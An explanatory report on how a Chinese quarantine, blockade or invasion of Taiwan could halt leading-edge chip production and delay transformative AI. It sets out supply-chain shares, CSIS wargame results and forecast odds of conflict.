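# Great-power conflict over Taiwan and the disruption of leading-edge chip supply

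## The argument in outline, and the facts about chips it needs

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people, roughly 160 kilometres off the coast of China. Its factories make most of the world's leading-edge chips, which are logic chips made with the newest manufacturing processes, currently those sold as about 5 nanometres and below. (The number is a brand name and no longer matches a measured feature of the chip.) AI companies train and run their models on AI accelerators, processors that firms such as Nvidia design and that depend on these factories. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might fight to stop it. A blockade or a war could therefore cut off the computing power that AI progress depends on. If AI then slowed for years, people choosing today which of the world's problems to work on might want to choose differently.

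The dispute goes back to 1949, when the government of the Republic of China lost a civil war on the mainland and retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island, which elects its own president and has its own army and currency, though only about a dozen states recognise it. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing that May, Chinese state media reported that Xi had warned of conflict if the two countries mishandled the Taiwan issue. The United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and it supplies the island with defensive weapons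 under the Taiwan Relations Act, also passed in 1979. No treaty obliges the United States to fight for Taiwan, and American presidents have usually declined to say whether they would, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Trump has blurred the position further by saying, in the context of arms sales, that Taiwan was a "very good negotiating chip", as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported in 2026.

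### The five premises

The argument that a conflict over Taiwan should change today's priorities has five premises:

1. A conflict over Taiwan may well come before transformative AI.
2. The conflict would stop most leading-edge chip production.
3. Replacing that production would take years.
4. Transformative AI would therefore arrive years later than it otherwise would.
5. In that delayed world some causes are worth more than they seem now, so resources should lean towards them today.

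Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, a system that could do every office job would not yet qualify if there were only enough chips for it to do a few thousand of them. The date when transformative AI arrives therefore depends on the supply of chips both for training a model and for running it across an economy.

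The first four premises form a chain. The probability of a delayed world, one in which a conflict has put off transformative AI by years, is the product of the probabilities of the links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have held. As an illustration, if someone gives a 30 per cent chance to the conflict coming first and 80 per cent to each of the next three steps, the probability of a delayed world is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15 per cent. Even mild doubts about each link make the whole chain much less likely. The claim that the conflict comes first is the one most exposed to events outside the Taiwan Strait, because every sign that transformative AI is close makes it less likely, whatever China does.

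The fifth premise is that some slow projects are worth more if transformative AI is delayed. Someone who expects it within a few years has a reason to neglect such projects, because AI will either finish them cheaply or make them irrelevant. That reason no longer applies if AI is delayed. A delay can matter even if it is unlikely. If a project is worth ten times as much with a delay as without one, and the probability of a delay is 15 per cent, its expected value is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 10, or 2.35 times what a planner who ignored the possibility would estimate. This example doesn't show that any real project has such a ratio.

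Causes here are problem areas, such as nuclear risk or pandemics, among which donors and researchers choose. The work that might gain falls under three headings:

- Prevention makes the conflict less likely. An example is a telephone line that American and Chinese commanders reliably answer, so that a collision between two ships stays a collision.
- Damage limitation reduces the harm if the conflict comes anyway. A reserve of the chips that hospitals and power grids need would count.
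- Long-horizon investment pays off only because transformative AI is late. Think of a fifteen-year vaccine programme that AI would have overtaken had it arrived on time.

These measures depend on the premises to very different degrees. The telephone line is worth having even if every fab restarts within a month, because a war between two nuclear powers would be a catastrophe regardless of its effect on chip supply. The argument gives no additional reason for the vaccine programme unless every step in it holds.

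### One accelerator, from design to server

Nvidia designs Blackwell, a widely used data-centre accelerator, in the United States. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), American companies do most of the world's AI chip design, with Nvidia in the lead, AMD competing with it, and Broadcom helping large data-centre operators such as Google design their own chips. Nvidia does not own a fab, a factory that makes chips.

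TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It builds up the circuits on 12-inch silicon discs called wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A wafer from the process Blackwell uses costs about $18,500, according to an estimate in *Methodology*, the notes to a dataset on chip components from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the bare pieces of circuitry that do the computing. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan, although its plant in Phoenix, Arizona, now makes some Blackwell dies.

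The dies are of little use without memory that can feed them data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists three companies that make it, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. It has become the most expensive part of an accelerator, rising from about half of component costs in early 2024 to about two-thirds by late 2025. It is the only major component that the industry does not get primarily from a Taiwanese company.

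The memory then goes to Taiwan, where advanced packaging joins it to the processor to make a working accelerator. TSMC's version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that carries far more connections than ordinary packaging can. A Blackwell has two very large compute dies and eight stacks of memory on one interposer. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reported that all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was in Taiwan. Dies made in Phoenix therefore crossed the Pacific for packaging, and no American fab had yet produced an accelerator that didn't depend on Taiwan.

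The pipeline from finished wafer to sold accelerator is short. Epoch AI's dataset assumes that it takes about ten weeks, including about eight for packaging, final assembly and testing.

Assemblers then mount the accelerators on boards and fit these into racks with power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese companies also dominate this stage, with Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta among the leaders. The Lowy Institute puts Taiwan's share of the world's AI servers at around 90 per cent, though this may include factories its companies run abroad. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan.

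A customer who buys AI chips from another designer instead of Nvidia can still depend on Taiwan, because TSMC also manufactures chips for Nvidia's competitors. TSMC makes AMD's MI300X, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and OpenAI turned to TSMC for Jalapeño, the first AI chip of its own.

### How much of each step Taiwan does

The most commonly quoted figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic is 92 per cent. It comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. The report measured manufacturing capacity at processes below 10 nanometres, using data mostly from 2019, and placed the other 8 per cent in South Korea. A briefing for the US International Trade Commission, *Taiwan* (Jones and Krulikowski, 2024), gave 92 per cent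 as a figure for 2021. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, includes it in a table of "2025 market figures", although its source dates from 2021.

The same two bodies had revised it long before then. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) puts the 2022 split of capacity below 10 nanometres at 69 per cent for Taiwan and 31 per cent for South Korea. The drop in Taiwan's share is odd, because even if Taiwan had added no capacity after the first count, South Korea's would have had to grow fivefold in about three years to produce it, and Taiwan was in fact expanding fast. Samsung's growth may explain some of the change, but a different way of counting fabs probably explains some too.

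Taiwan's measured share depends as much on how chips are classified as on the year. Both counts give the United States nothing below 10 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* suggests a reason for 2022: Intel had renamed its best process "Intel 7", but the analysts apparently still classed it as a 10-nanometre process, just outside the cutoff. The market research firm TrendForce set the cutoff at 16/14 nanometres and gave Taiwan 68 per cent for 2023, but 80 per cent of the capacity that uses extreme-ultraviolet machines, as van Gerven reported in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. The OECD's *The chip landscape* uses the broadest definition, all logic below 20 nanometres. It counts 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan in September 2025, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, expressed as the equivalent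 number of smaller 8-inch wafers. The OECD's dataset has 48 such fabs with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which implies about 45 per cent for Taiwan.

The narrow definition of "leading-edge" is the right one for AI, because the main AI accelerators use 3-to-5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had 85 to 95 per cent of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below in 2024 and 2025. It gives a range because the 90 per cent that analysts usually cite may include older 7-nanometre lines.

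| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity below 10 nm, in Taiwan | about 2019 | 92% | Varas and colleagues |
| Capacity below 10 nm, in Taiwan | 2022 | 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Capacity at 16/14 nm and below, in Taiwan | 2023 | 68% | van Gerven |
| Capacity using extreme-ultraviolet machines, in Taiwan | 2023 | 80% | van Gerven |
| Logic capacity below 20 nm, in Taiwan | September 2025 | about 45% | OECD, by calculation |
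| Capacity at 5 nm and below, TSMC in all locations | 2024–2025 | 85–95% | Epoch AI |

The last row gives TSMC's share, which must be somewhat higher than Taiwan's because TSMC also runs the Arizona plant. A sensible working range for Taiwan in 2026 is 80 to 90 per cent, though this is inferred from the company figure rather than from a count of fabs. The range is close to the old 92 per cent partly by coincidence, since it covers newer processes in a different year. TSMC intends to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan, partly because the government fears losing the "silicon shield", the protection that the chips are thought to give the island.

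Foundry revenue is often confused with these measures. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts the whole island above 78 per cent. Both figures include chips made on old processes, such as washing machine controllers, as well as new ones like Nvidia's Blackwell, so we can infer little from them about AI hardware.

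Advanced packaging is at least as concentrated. TSMC holds about 90 per cent of it, according to the TrendForce figure that Akimitsu uses, and all of that is in Taiwan because the company's CoWoS lines are all there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might verify agreements on AI, finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield. The CoWoS lines grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected.

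Packaging gets much less attention than the 92 per cent, but it probably matters more to the claim that a conflict would stop the supply of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, because phones, laptops and network equipment compete for the same wafers. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the 10 to 20 per cent of capacity elsewhere could in theory cover roughly what AI used that year, provided every other buyer gave up its share. In practice it would cover less, because a design made for TSMC's process needs rework before Samsung or Intel can produce it, and AI demand for these wafers is growing. Logic production still has some slack, but packaging has almost none, because the same four companies already used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity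 in 2025, and nearly all of that capacity was in Taiwan.

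## Quarantine, blockade and invasion

A conflict could stop Taiwan's fabs and packaging lines by cutting off their power, holding up their supplies and exports, or wrecking the buildings. Which of these happen depends largely on the form the conflict takes. In a quarantine, China's coast guard inspects or turns back selected ships bound for Taiwan. In a blockade, China's armed forces close the island's sea and air traffic. In an invasion, Chinese troops land and try to take the island. Much of the public work on all three comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

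| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Coast guard and maritime safety agency, with the navy behind them | Navy, air force and missile forces | All the armed forces, including landing troops |
| What stops | Selected ships or goods; food and medicine can pass | In principle, all traffic in and out | All traffic, and ordinary life wherever there is fighting |
| Legal standing | Not in itself an act of war; China would call it policing | An act of war between states | An act of war between states; China would call it an internal matter |

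### Why the name matters

A country that declares a blockade is legally required to announce it, enforce it in practice, and apply it equally to the ships of every nation. A quarantine is selective, and the US Navy's legal handbook gives its goal as de-escalation and a return to the earlier state of affairs. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) applies the handbook to Taiwan. China would probably cite the American precedent of 1962, when President Kennedy had the navy stop offensive weapons on their way to Cuba and called the operation a quarantine.

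China has good reason to call the operation a "quarantine" rather than a blockade. It regards Taiwan as a province, so it would describe the inspections as domestic law enforcement. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, warned at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that China could do so no matter how military the operation looked. Cancian thinks the United States would have a weak legal case, because it doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state either. It could still object if China offered to lift the quarantine only once Taiwan gave up its system of government, because the operation would then go far beyond the limited purpose in the handbook. The Taiwan Strait is also an international strait, so China may not close it to ships that are only passing through, even if its quarrel with Taiwan were purely internal.

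A quarantine could escalate into a blockade, and a blockade into an invasion. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (2024) concludes that a quarantine alone could not inflict enough pain to make Taiwan surrender, so China would have to take open military action to force a surrender. A blockade might include heavy strikes on military bases, ports and energy infrastructure, according to NSI's *China's Options for Taiwan Short of an Invasion* (2024), a summary of a talk by the same CSIS researchers. Such strikes could also prepare for a landing.

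Analysts disagree about whether China would use a blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Lonnie Henley, a former US defence intelligence officer, expects it to do so, and thinks another blockade could follow a failed invasion. Cancian thinks a blockade would be a poor first step because it would put other countries on alert and China might lose ships it needed for the landing. The disagreement may be mostly about timing, since a blockade that began months before the landing would give the other side much more warning than one that began a few days before.

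China might also get its way without a quarantine, blockade or invasion. *From Coercion to Capitulation*, by the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, describes a campaign of political and military pressure intended to make Taiwan settle before China needs a full blockade.

### Inspections that delay gas and chips

The CSIS quarantine study presents two hypothetical scenarios based on tabletop exercises, private consultations and surveys of experts. In the limited scenario, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives shipping companies 48 hours' notice. It puts more than ten patrol vessels off the port of Kaohsiung, which handles about 57 per cent of Taiwan's maritime trade, and keeps nearly 30 warships further out to discourage interference. The patrols search only one or two ships in a week. If about three-quarters of shipping companies file the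 paperwork, China can claim success and start to reduce its forces.

In the full version, the quarantine zone surrounds the whole island. China sends more than three dozen ships, about a quarter of its ocean-going law-enforcement fleet, which stop at least one or two ships a day for over two weeks and seize several. Many companies delay their shipments because they can't tell how strictly China will enforce the rules, and trade drops noticeably even though the ports remain open. Taiwan's coast guard has ten ocean-going ships, compared with more than 150 in China's. Only 13 per cent of the American experts surveyed were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

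Now suppose that the coast guard lets food through but holds up gas tankers and chip exports. Judged by who acts and by what passes, this is a quarantine. Its effect on the power supply could be much closer to that of a blockade. FDD (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, reports that Taiwan imports about 98 per cent of its energy and generates almost half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas. Gas is difficult to store, because it has to stay at about minus 162 degrees Celsius. In 2025 Taiwan had reserves of:

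- 11 to 12 days of natural gas
- 40 to 42 days of coal
- 146 days of oil, very little of which normally goes to power stations

Cancian estimates that five tankers carry about a week's supply of gas for Taiwan. The patrols in the full quarantine scenario stop 7 to 14 ships a week, so China could detain every gas tanker without stopping more ships than the scenario already assumes.

The length of the delay matters less than whether the tankers get through. If inspectors hold every tanker for five days, Taiwan loses five days' supply once, and gas then arrives at the old rate, provided there are enough tankers to cover the longer trips. A 12-day reserve would last 24 days if inspectors turned back half the tankers, and 12 days if they turned back all of them. A policy that China described as a delay could therefore cause either a minor disruption or an emergency, and outsiders might need two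 weeks to tell the difference.

Fox News reported a warning from two analysts, Singleton and Montgomery, that an "energy quarantine" could halve power generation within weeks and force leaders to choose between hospitals and chipmakers. In Cancian's model, losing gas alone reduces electricity only to 73 per cent of its normal level, and chip production continues. The model assumes that the government moves fuel from factories to power stations, and it includes a nuclear plant that supplied about 6 per cent of Taiwan's electricity until it closed in May 2025. The true figure would probably be somewhat lower, but gas inspections alone need not stop the fabs if the government gives them priority and coal ships still get in.

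Chip exports are harder for a coast guard to hold up, because finished chips can leave by air. China could require airlines to file customs declarations and threaten the business of any that refused. When it declared an air defence identification zone over much of the East China Sea in 2013, many airlines complied with its rules. If an airline ignored the order to file declarations, China would have to let the flight go or send fighters after it. If the fighters forced airliners to turn back, the armed forces would be leading the operation, which would make it a blockade.

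It is sensible to classify the case by who enforces the rules, so it counts as a quarantine until China's military takes over. This classification is of little use for judging chip supply, which is better measured by how much fuel reaches the island.

### Twenty weeks without normal shipping

Cancian and a CSIS team ran 26 wargames set in 2028 to see what would happen if China tried to cut off Taiwan's shipping. They called every version a "blockade", including one involving only the coast guard. In 21 of the games, the team fixed in advance how far each side would escalate. Project staff played these in one-week steps for 20 weeks of game time, working out how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how the cargo affected electricity and industry. In the other five games, about 50 outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, played the governments of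 China, Taiwan, the United States and Japan and could choose whether to escalate or back down.

The team first calculated what would happen if nothing got through. Gas runs out in the third week, and electricity drops to 73 per cent. Coal runs out in the ninth week, electricity falls to 24 per cent, and chip production stops along with nearly all other manufacturing. Oil runs out in week 21, and electricity falls to 17 per cent. Food lasts about nine months.

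In the games themselves some ships always set out, and the results varied enormously:

| China's methods | Who resists | Merchant shipping | Taiwan's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan, within its own waters | 13% of ships get through | Below 50% by about week 9 |
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force, further out | No losses from week 3 | Lowest point 61%; conditions normal by week 14 |
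| Submarines and mines | Taiwan, within its own waters | 387 ships destroyed | About 30% from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan and limited US forces | Very low losses | 100% from week 7 |
| All forces, at sea only | Taiwan and limited US forces | 11% of 1,884 sailings destroyed | About 80% on average for 13 weeks, then 100% |
| All forces, including strikes on Taiwan's power grid | Taiwan and limited US forces | 153 ships destroyed | Zero in week 5; never above 10% afterwards |
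| All forces, including strikes on Taiwan's power grid | US forces that also strike China | 5% of 1,808 sailings destroyed | 13% in the worst week; not back to normal by week 20 |

The first row is another hard case, because the coast guard acts alone but keeps out almost everything. The second row shows why such an operation might not remain limited to the coast guard. When Taiwan used its armed forces against the boarding parties, it destroyed hundreds of Chinese vessels within weeks. China would then have to give up or send in its navy. Once China used submarines, Taiwan could not cope alone, and the United States came under pressure to escalate.

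Bombing the power grid reduced electricity more than the loss of ships did. In the last two rows, imports recovered by about the middle of the game, but the damaged grid could not use the fuel. In the version with limited US forces, hardening the grid raised average electricity from about 10 per cent to about 75 per cent. However, the team had assumed that hardening would halve the damage from each ton of explosives and double the speed of repairs, so much of that improvement followed from the assumptions.

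Taiwan ends some of the 26 war games with a full electricity supply and others with almost none. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) presents a fall to 20 per cent of normal electricity as a conclusion of the games, but the figure comes from Cancian's separate analysis of what an airlift could sustain.

Deaths rose steeply with escalation. When China used submarines and mines and Taiwan's navy fought without American help, about 2,250 people died on Taiwan's side and about 200 on China's. In the general war shown in the last row, the United States and its partners lost about 20,500 people and China about 13,500. These estimates include only people aboard lost ships and aircraft, not anyone killed on land.

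In all five of the games in which players chose for themselves, naval forces fired on each other and people died. Two escalated to general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam. In two others, the players found or discussed a way out of the conflict. One of these, which had the fewest deaths of the five at about 500, ended with China and Japan agreeing to escort merchant ships to Taiwan together. In the remaining game, the United States refused to escort convoys and instead seized ships bound for China at distant straits, while China and Taiwan kept fighting. Most teams were reluctant to escalate. They tended to answer a perceived escalation with a small one meant as a signal, which the other side often misread.

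### Three or four weeks of invasion

In an earlier project, *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran 24 war games of a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026. They derived the rules from weapons data and from past campaigns such as Normandy and Okinawa. They used the assumptions they thought most likely in three games, then changed one or more of them in the rest. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, each turn covered three and a half days and most games lasted three to four weeks of game time.

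Every invasion in the 24 games opened with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. The Chinese navy then surrounded the island, so each invasion included a blockade. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers crossed the strait in military landing craft and civilian ferries. Under the most likely assumptions, the landing soon foundered. Taiwan's army held the invaders near the beaches while American submarines and aircraft sank the ships supplying them. Taiwan stayed outside Beijing's control in most games.

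The defenders paid heavily for this. The losses, mostly under the same assumptions, were roughly as follows:

| | Ships | Aircraft | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Typically 2 aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships | Hundreds, counting Japan's | About 3,200 troops |
| Taiwan | Most of its navy | Most of its air force | Army "severely degraded" but unbroken |
| China | Navy "in shambles" and the core of its landing fleet broken | About 150 fighters | About 10,000 troops, plus tens of thousands captured |

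The troop losses come from Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost*, and the number of Chinese fighters from The EurAsian Times' *10,000 PLA Troops Killed, 150 Fighter Jets Shot Down*. About 90 per cent of the aircraft losses were on the ground, so the team recommended stronger shelters at air bases in Japan and Guam. After a successful defence, Taiwan was left without electricity or basic services, which is the important result for the chip industry.

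### What the games can support

Wargames are good at showing which factors affect the outcome. The CSIS team could replay a blockade with and without American help, or with more tankers, and compare the results under the same rules. Gas repeatedly ran out first, however the players fought. This is probably the most reliable finding in the blockade study, because it depends on the size of Taiwan's storage tanks and requires no guesses about how well a missile works.

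Two of the five free-play games ended in general war, but this does not mean that the probability of one is 40 per cent. Every game began after China had already decided to act, and no one from China took part. Both projects also assumed that Taiwan would resist. If it gave in during the first week, as it might if it expected no help, almost none of the fighting in the games would happen. The blockade games have no winner, because the outcome depends on which side gives in first, which the team did not try to predict. These games also left out nuclear weapons, which the team had studied in a separate set of games.

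Official wargames may produce worse results for America than the public ones. The American military keeps its results secret, but The Washington Times (2023) reported that analysts and organisers said China often won. A critic interviewed in The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) thought the CSIS team was "quite dismissive" of these results, and doubted that the official games worked very differently. Outsiders can't settle the matter, but they can see which assumptions produce the favourable outcomes in the public games, such as the use of American bases in Japan.

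In the blockade games, chip production continues until electricity is very short because the designers gave chipmakers high priority for power. When total electricity falls to 40 per cent of normal, chip and electronics makers still receive 56 per cent of their usual supply. At 20 per cent, they receive only 8 per cent. This is a reasonable guess about what the government would do, but the games did not test it, and a government facing hospitals without power might ration differently. The model also assumes that chemicals and gases for the fabs can still arrive by air.

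### How long each would last, and what would be left of the fabs

A quarantine could be over in one to three weeks, although CSIS expects China to keep more patrol ships around the island afterwards, and China could repeat the operation at any time. The fabs would survive undamaged, and production would be in danger only if China held back fuel shipments for longer than the reserves lasted. A short quarantine would therefore not satisfy the argument's second premise, which requires that most leading-edge production stop.

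A blockade could last for months. The games covered 20 weeks only because their designers stopped there, and past blockades have had no standard length. The American quarantine of Cuba lasted about a month, while the British blockade of Germany in the First World War took years to have a significant effect. Taiwan's small fuel reserves suggest that a crisis would come much sooner there. If nothing got through, chip production would stop in about the ninth week on Cancian's main assumptions. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, production would halve in the third week and electricity would reach crisis level in the seventh. Taiwan has now closed its last reactor, so the actual timing would probably fall between the two.

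Taiwan's chip fabs would survive a blockade if China didn't bomb the island. If American convoys broke through, electricity could be back to normal in roughly 7 to 13 weeks, and Taiwan might lose months of chip output or less. If Taiwan surrendered instead, Beijing would control the fabs, and foreign suppliers might refuse to keep them running. Strikes on the power grid would prolong the interruption in either case.

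An invasion might be decided fastest, since most of the war games reached an outcome within three or four weeks. The wider war could last much longer, particularly if China fell back on a blockade after a failed landing. The fabs would be at greater physical risk than in a quarantine or blockade. TSMC's main plants are on Taiwan's western side, facing China, where ground fighting could reach them. Even if the plants were undamaged, the loss of electricity across the island would stop them.

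## How likely a conflict is, and whether chips deter it or invite it

All the war games begin after China has decided to act against Taiwan. The argument's first premise, that a conflict may well come before transformative AI, depends on whether China makes that decision. Published estimates of the chance of conflict range from a few per cent to 70 per cent, largely because they cover different events over different periods.

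### Where the year 2027 comes from

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the US Senate that China might move against Taiwan within six years. Fox News reported that Washington came to call the years up to 2027 the "Davidson window". Two years later William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had ordered China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of their founding. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

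In late 2025 the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times (2026). In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. Both can be true, because China can aim to be ready for war by a certain date without planning to start one then. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the agencies' judgement does contradict the widespread reading of Burns's remark as a forecast of war.

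By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They thought so mainly because Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, once had seven members and now has two active ones, including Xi. One official said too many pieces were still missing for what would be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings. Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, concluded in March that the purges had in effect shelved an invasion for at least two years.

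China has gone to war poorly prepared when its leaders believed they faced an immediate threat. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, cites Korea in 1950, where Mao sent light infantry against much stronger American forces, and the 1962 war with India, which China fought just after a catastrophic famine. ICDS therefore expects Xi to hold back in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or crosses another of Beijing's red lines.

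Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, calls the 2027 countdown a mirage and thinks many observers overstate the likelihood of war. That is fair about the date, but most of the reasons for doubting an invasion in 2027 expire soon afterwards, because the PLA can replace its generals and the election will be over. The officials in The Straits Times expect Beijing to look harder at force from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row. A fourth term became more likely on 28 November 2026, when the party won 10 of Taiwan's 22 top local posts, up from 5 in 2022, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*. Trump has said that Xi told him China would not invade during his presidency, which ends in January 2029, but outsiders cannot check that or know whether Xi would feel bound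 by it.

### Odds of an invasion and odds of a blockade

The published intelligence judgements about 2027 contain no percentages, and they concern invasion. Forecasting platforms do give numbers, and some of them ask about blockades. On Metaculus, which combines the predictions of volunteers, the main question comes from the user casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* People bet play money on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, which copies its answer from Metaculus. They bet real money on Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*

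| What has to happen | Probability | Date of forecast | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | May 2026 | Manifold |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | 13% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
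| Blockade of at least 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 7% | June 2026 | Polymarket |

The invasion questions leave out a blockade with no landing, which could stop the fabs just as effectively. This exclusion is a little uncertain, though. When asked on Manifold whether a "massive, successful blockade" would count, the market's creator referred traders to the rules on Metaculus. The question about controlling half the island would count a surrender without a landing but leave out any war that Taiwan survived. Adding the odds of an invasion to the odds of a blockade would also be wrong, because an invasion would almost certainly include a blockade.

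Polymarket's odds of a blockade are an imperfect guide to whether chip production will stop, because they include harmless closures and omit some dangerous quarantines. To meet its definition, China must use or threaten force to keep foreign commercial traffic from moving normally through Taiwan's main ports or airports for at least 24 hours. A one-day closure would qualify, although Taiwan stores enough gas for 11 or 12 days. The definition excludes customs delays, incidents confined to small outlying islands, shipowners' own decisions to stay away, and the inspection of a single ship. China's coast guard could therefore hold up gas tankers over their paperwork for a month without clearly meeting the definition.

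If the risk is constant, Metaculus's 40 per cent chance of a blockade before 2030 works out at about 12 per cent a year. Polymarket's 7 per cent for roughly half a year is close to the same rate. This agreement is weak evidence, because only 90 people had answered the Metaculus question and traders had traded just $22,639 on the Polymarket one. Markets like this also tend to overprice unlikely events, since few people will tie up money for months to earn 7 per cent by betting against them.

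For invasion, the Metaculus figure implies a risk of about 5 per cent a year and the Manifold figure about 10. Manifold's traders may be more alarmed, or they may expect the risk to be concentrated after 2027. The two forecasts are consistent if the chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029, given none before, is about 24 per cent. American officials also lean towards a higher risk in those years, though none has publicly suggested a figure that high.

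Expert surveys are of limited help in judging how likely an invasion is. A comment from an automated account under Manifold's market cites CSIS surveys in which 63 per cent of experts called an invasion "possible" within ten years, but someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent could also give that answer. According to the same comment, only 27 per cent of the American experts thought China could invade successfully with its current forces. In May 2026 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company that Improve the News also quotes, still considered a deliberate invasion unlikely.

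China has neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since 1949. That record alone would suggest a risk of about 1 per cent a year, much lower than the platforms' estimates, though for most of that time China didn't have the navy to attempt either.

### A hundred ships in November

Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November 2026, the most in any month of the year. The total was still 27 per cent below November 2025 and 30 per cent below November 2024. Of the 294 flights, 137 crossed the median line, the unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait. These figures come from *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a monthly survey from George Mason University.

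The daily counts seem to vary with political events. The ministry counted 49 aircraft on 2 November, the highest figure of the year, but an average of four a day in the week around the APEC summit, which China hosted in Shenzhen. It counted none on 28 November, the day of Taiwan's local elections.

At sea, the ministry saw an average of 7.67 Chinese navy ships a day, again the highest monthly figure of 2026, with a peak of 12. Taiwan's coast guard recorded six incursions by its Chinese counterpart. Four were in restricted waters around Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese-held islands just off the Chinese coast. The other two were law-enforcement patrols east of Taiwan, which look more like practice for a quarantine because a full quarantine would have to cover that side of the island too.

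Much more was happening further out. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the region early in the month, as reported in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). By that account the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025, the last exercise around Taiwan that China had formally named. About 70 vessels were still operating on 13 November inside the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. (The ministry's figure of 12 is so much smaller because it covers only the waters near Taiwan.)

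The official said the drills included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities and that the ships came from three of China's regional commands. The official thought this suggested a rehearsal for a blockade and for wider operations in the Pacific. China announced no exercise and described its aircraft carrier's voyage as routine. The official called the activity "silent intimidation" and compared it to a robber pointing a gun at a bank teller through a coat pocket so that nobody sets off the alarm.

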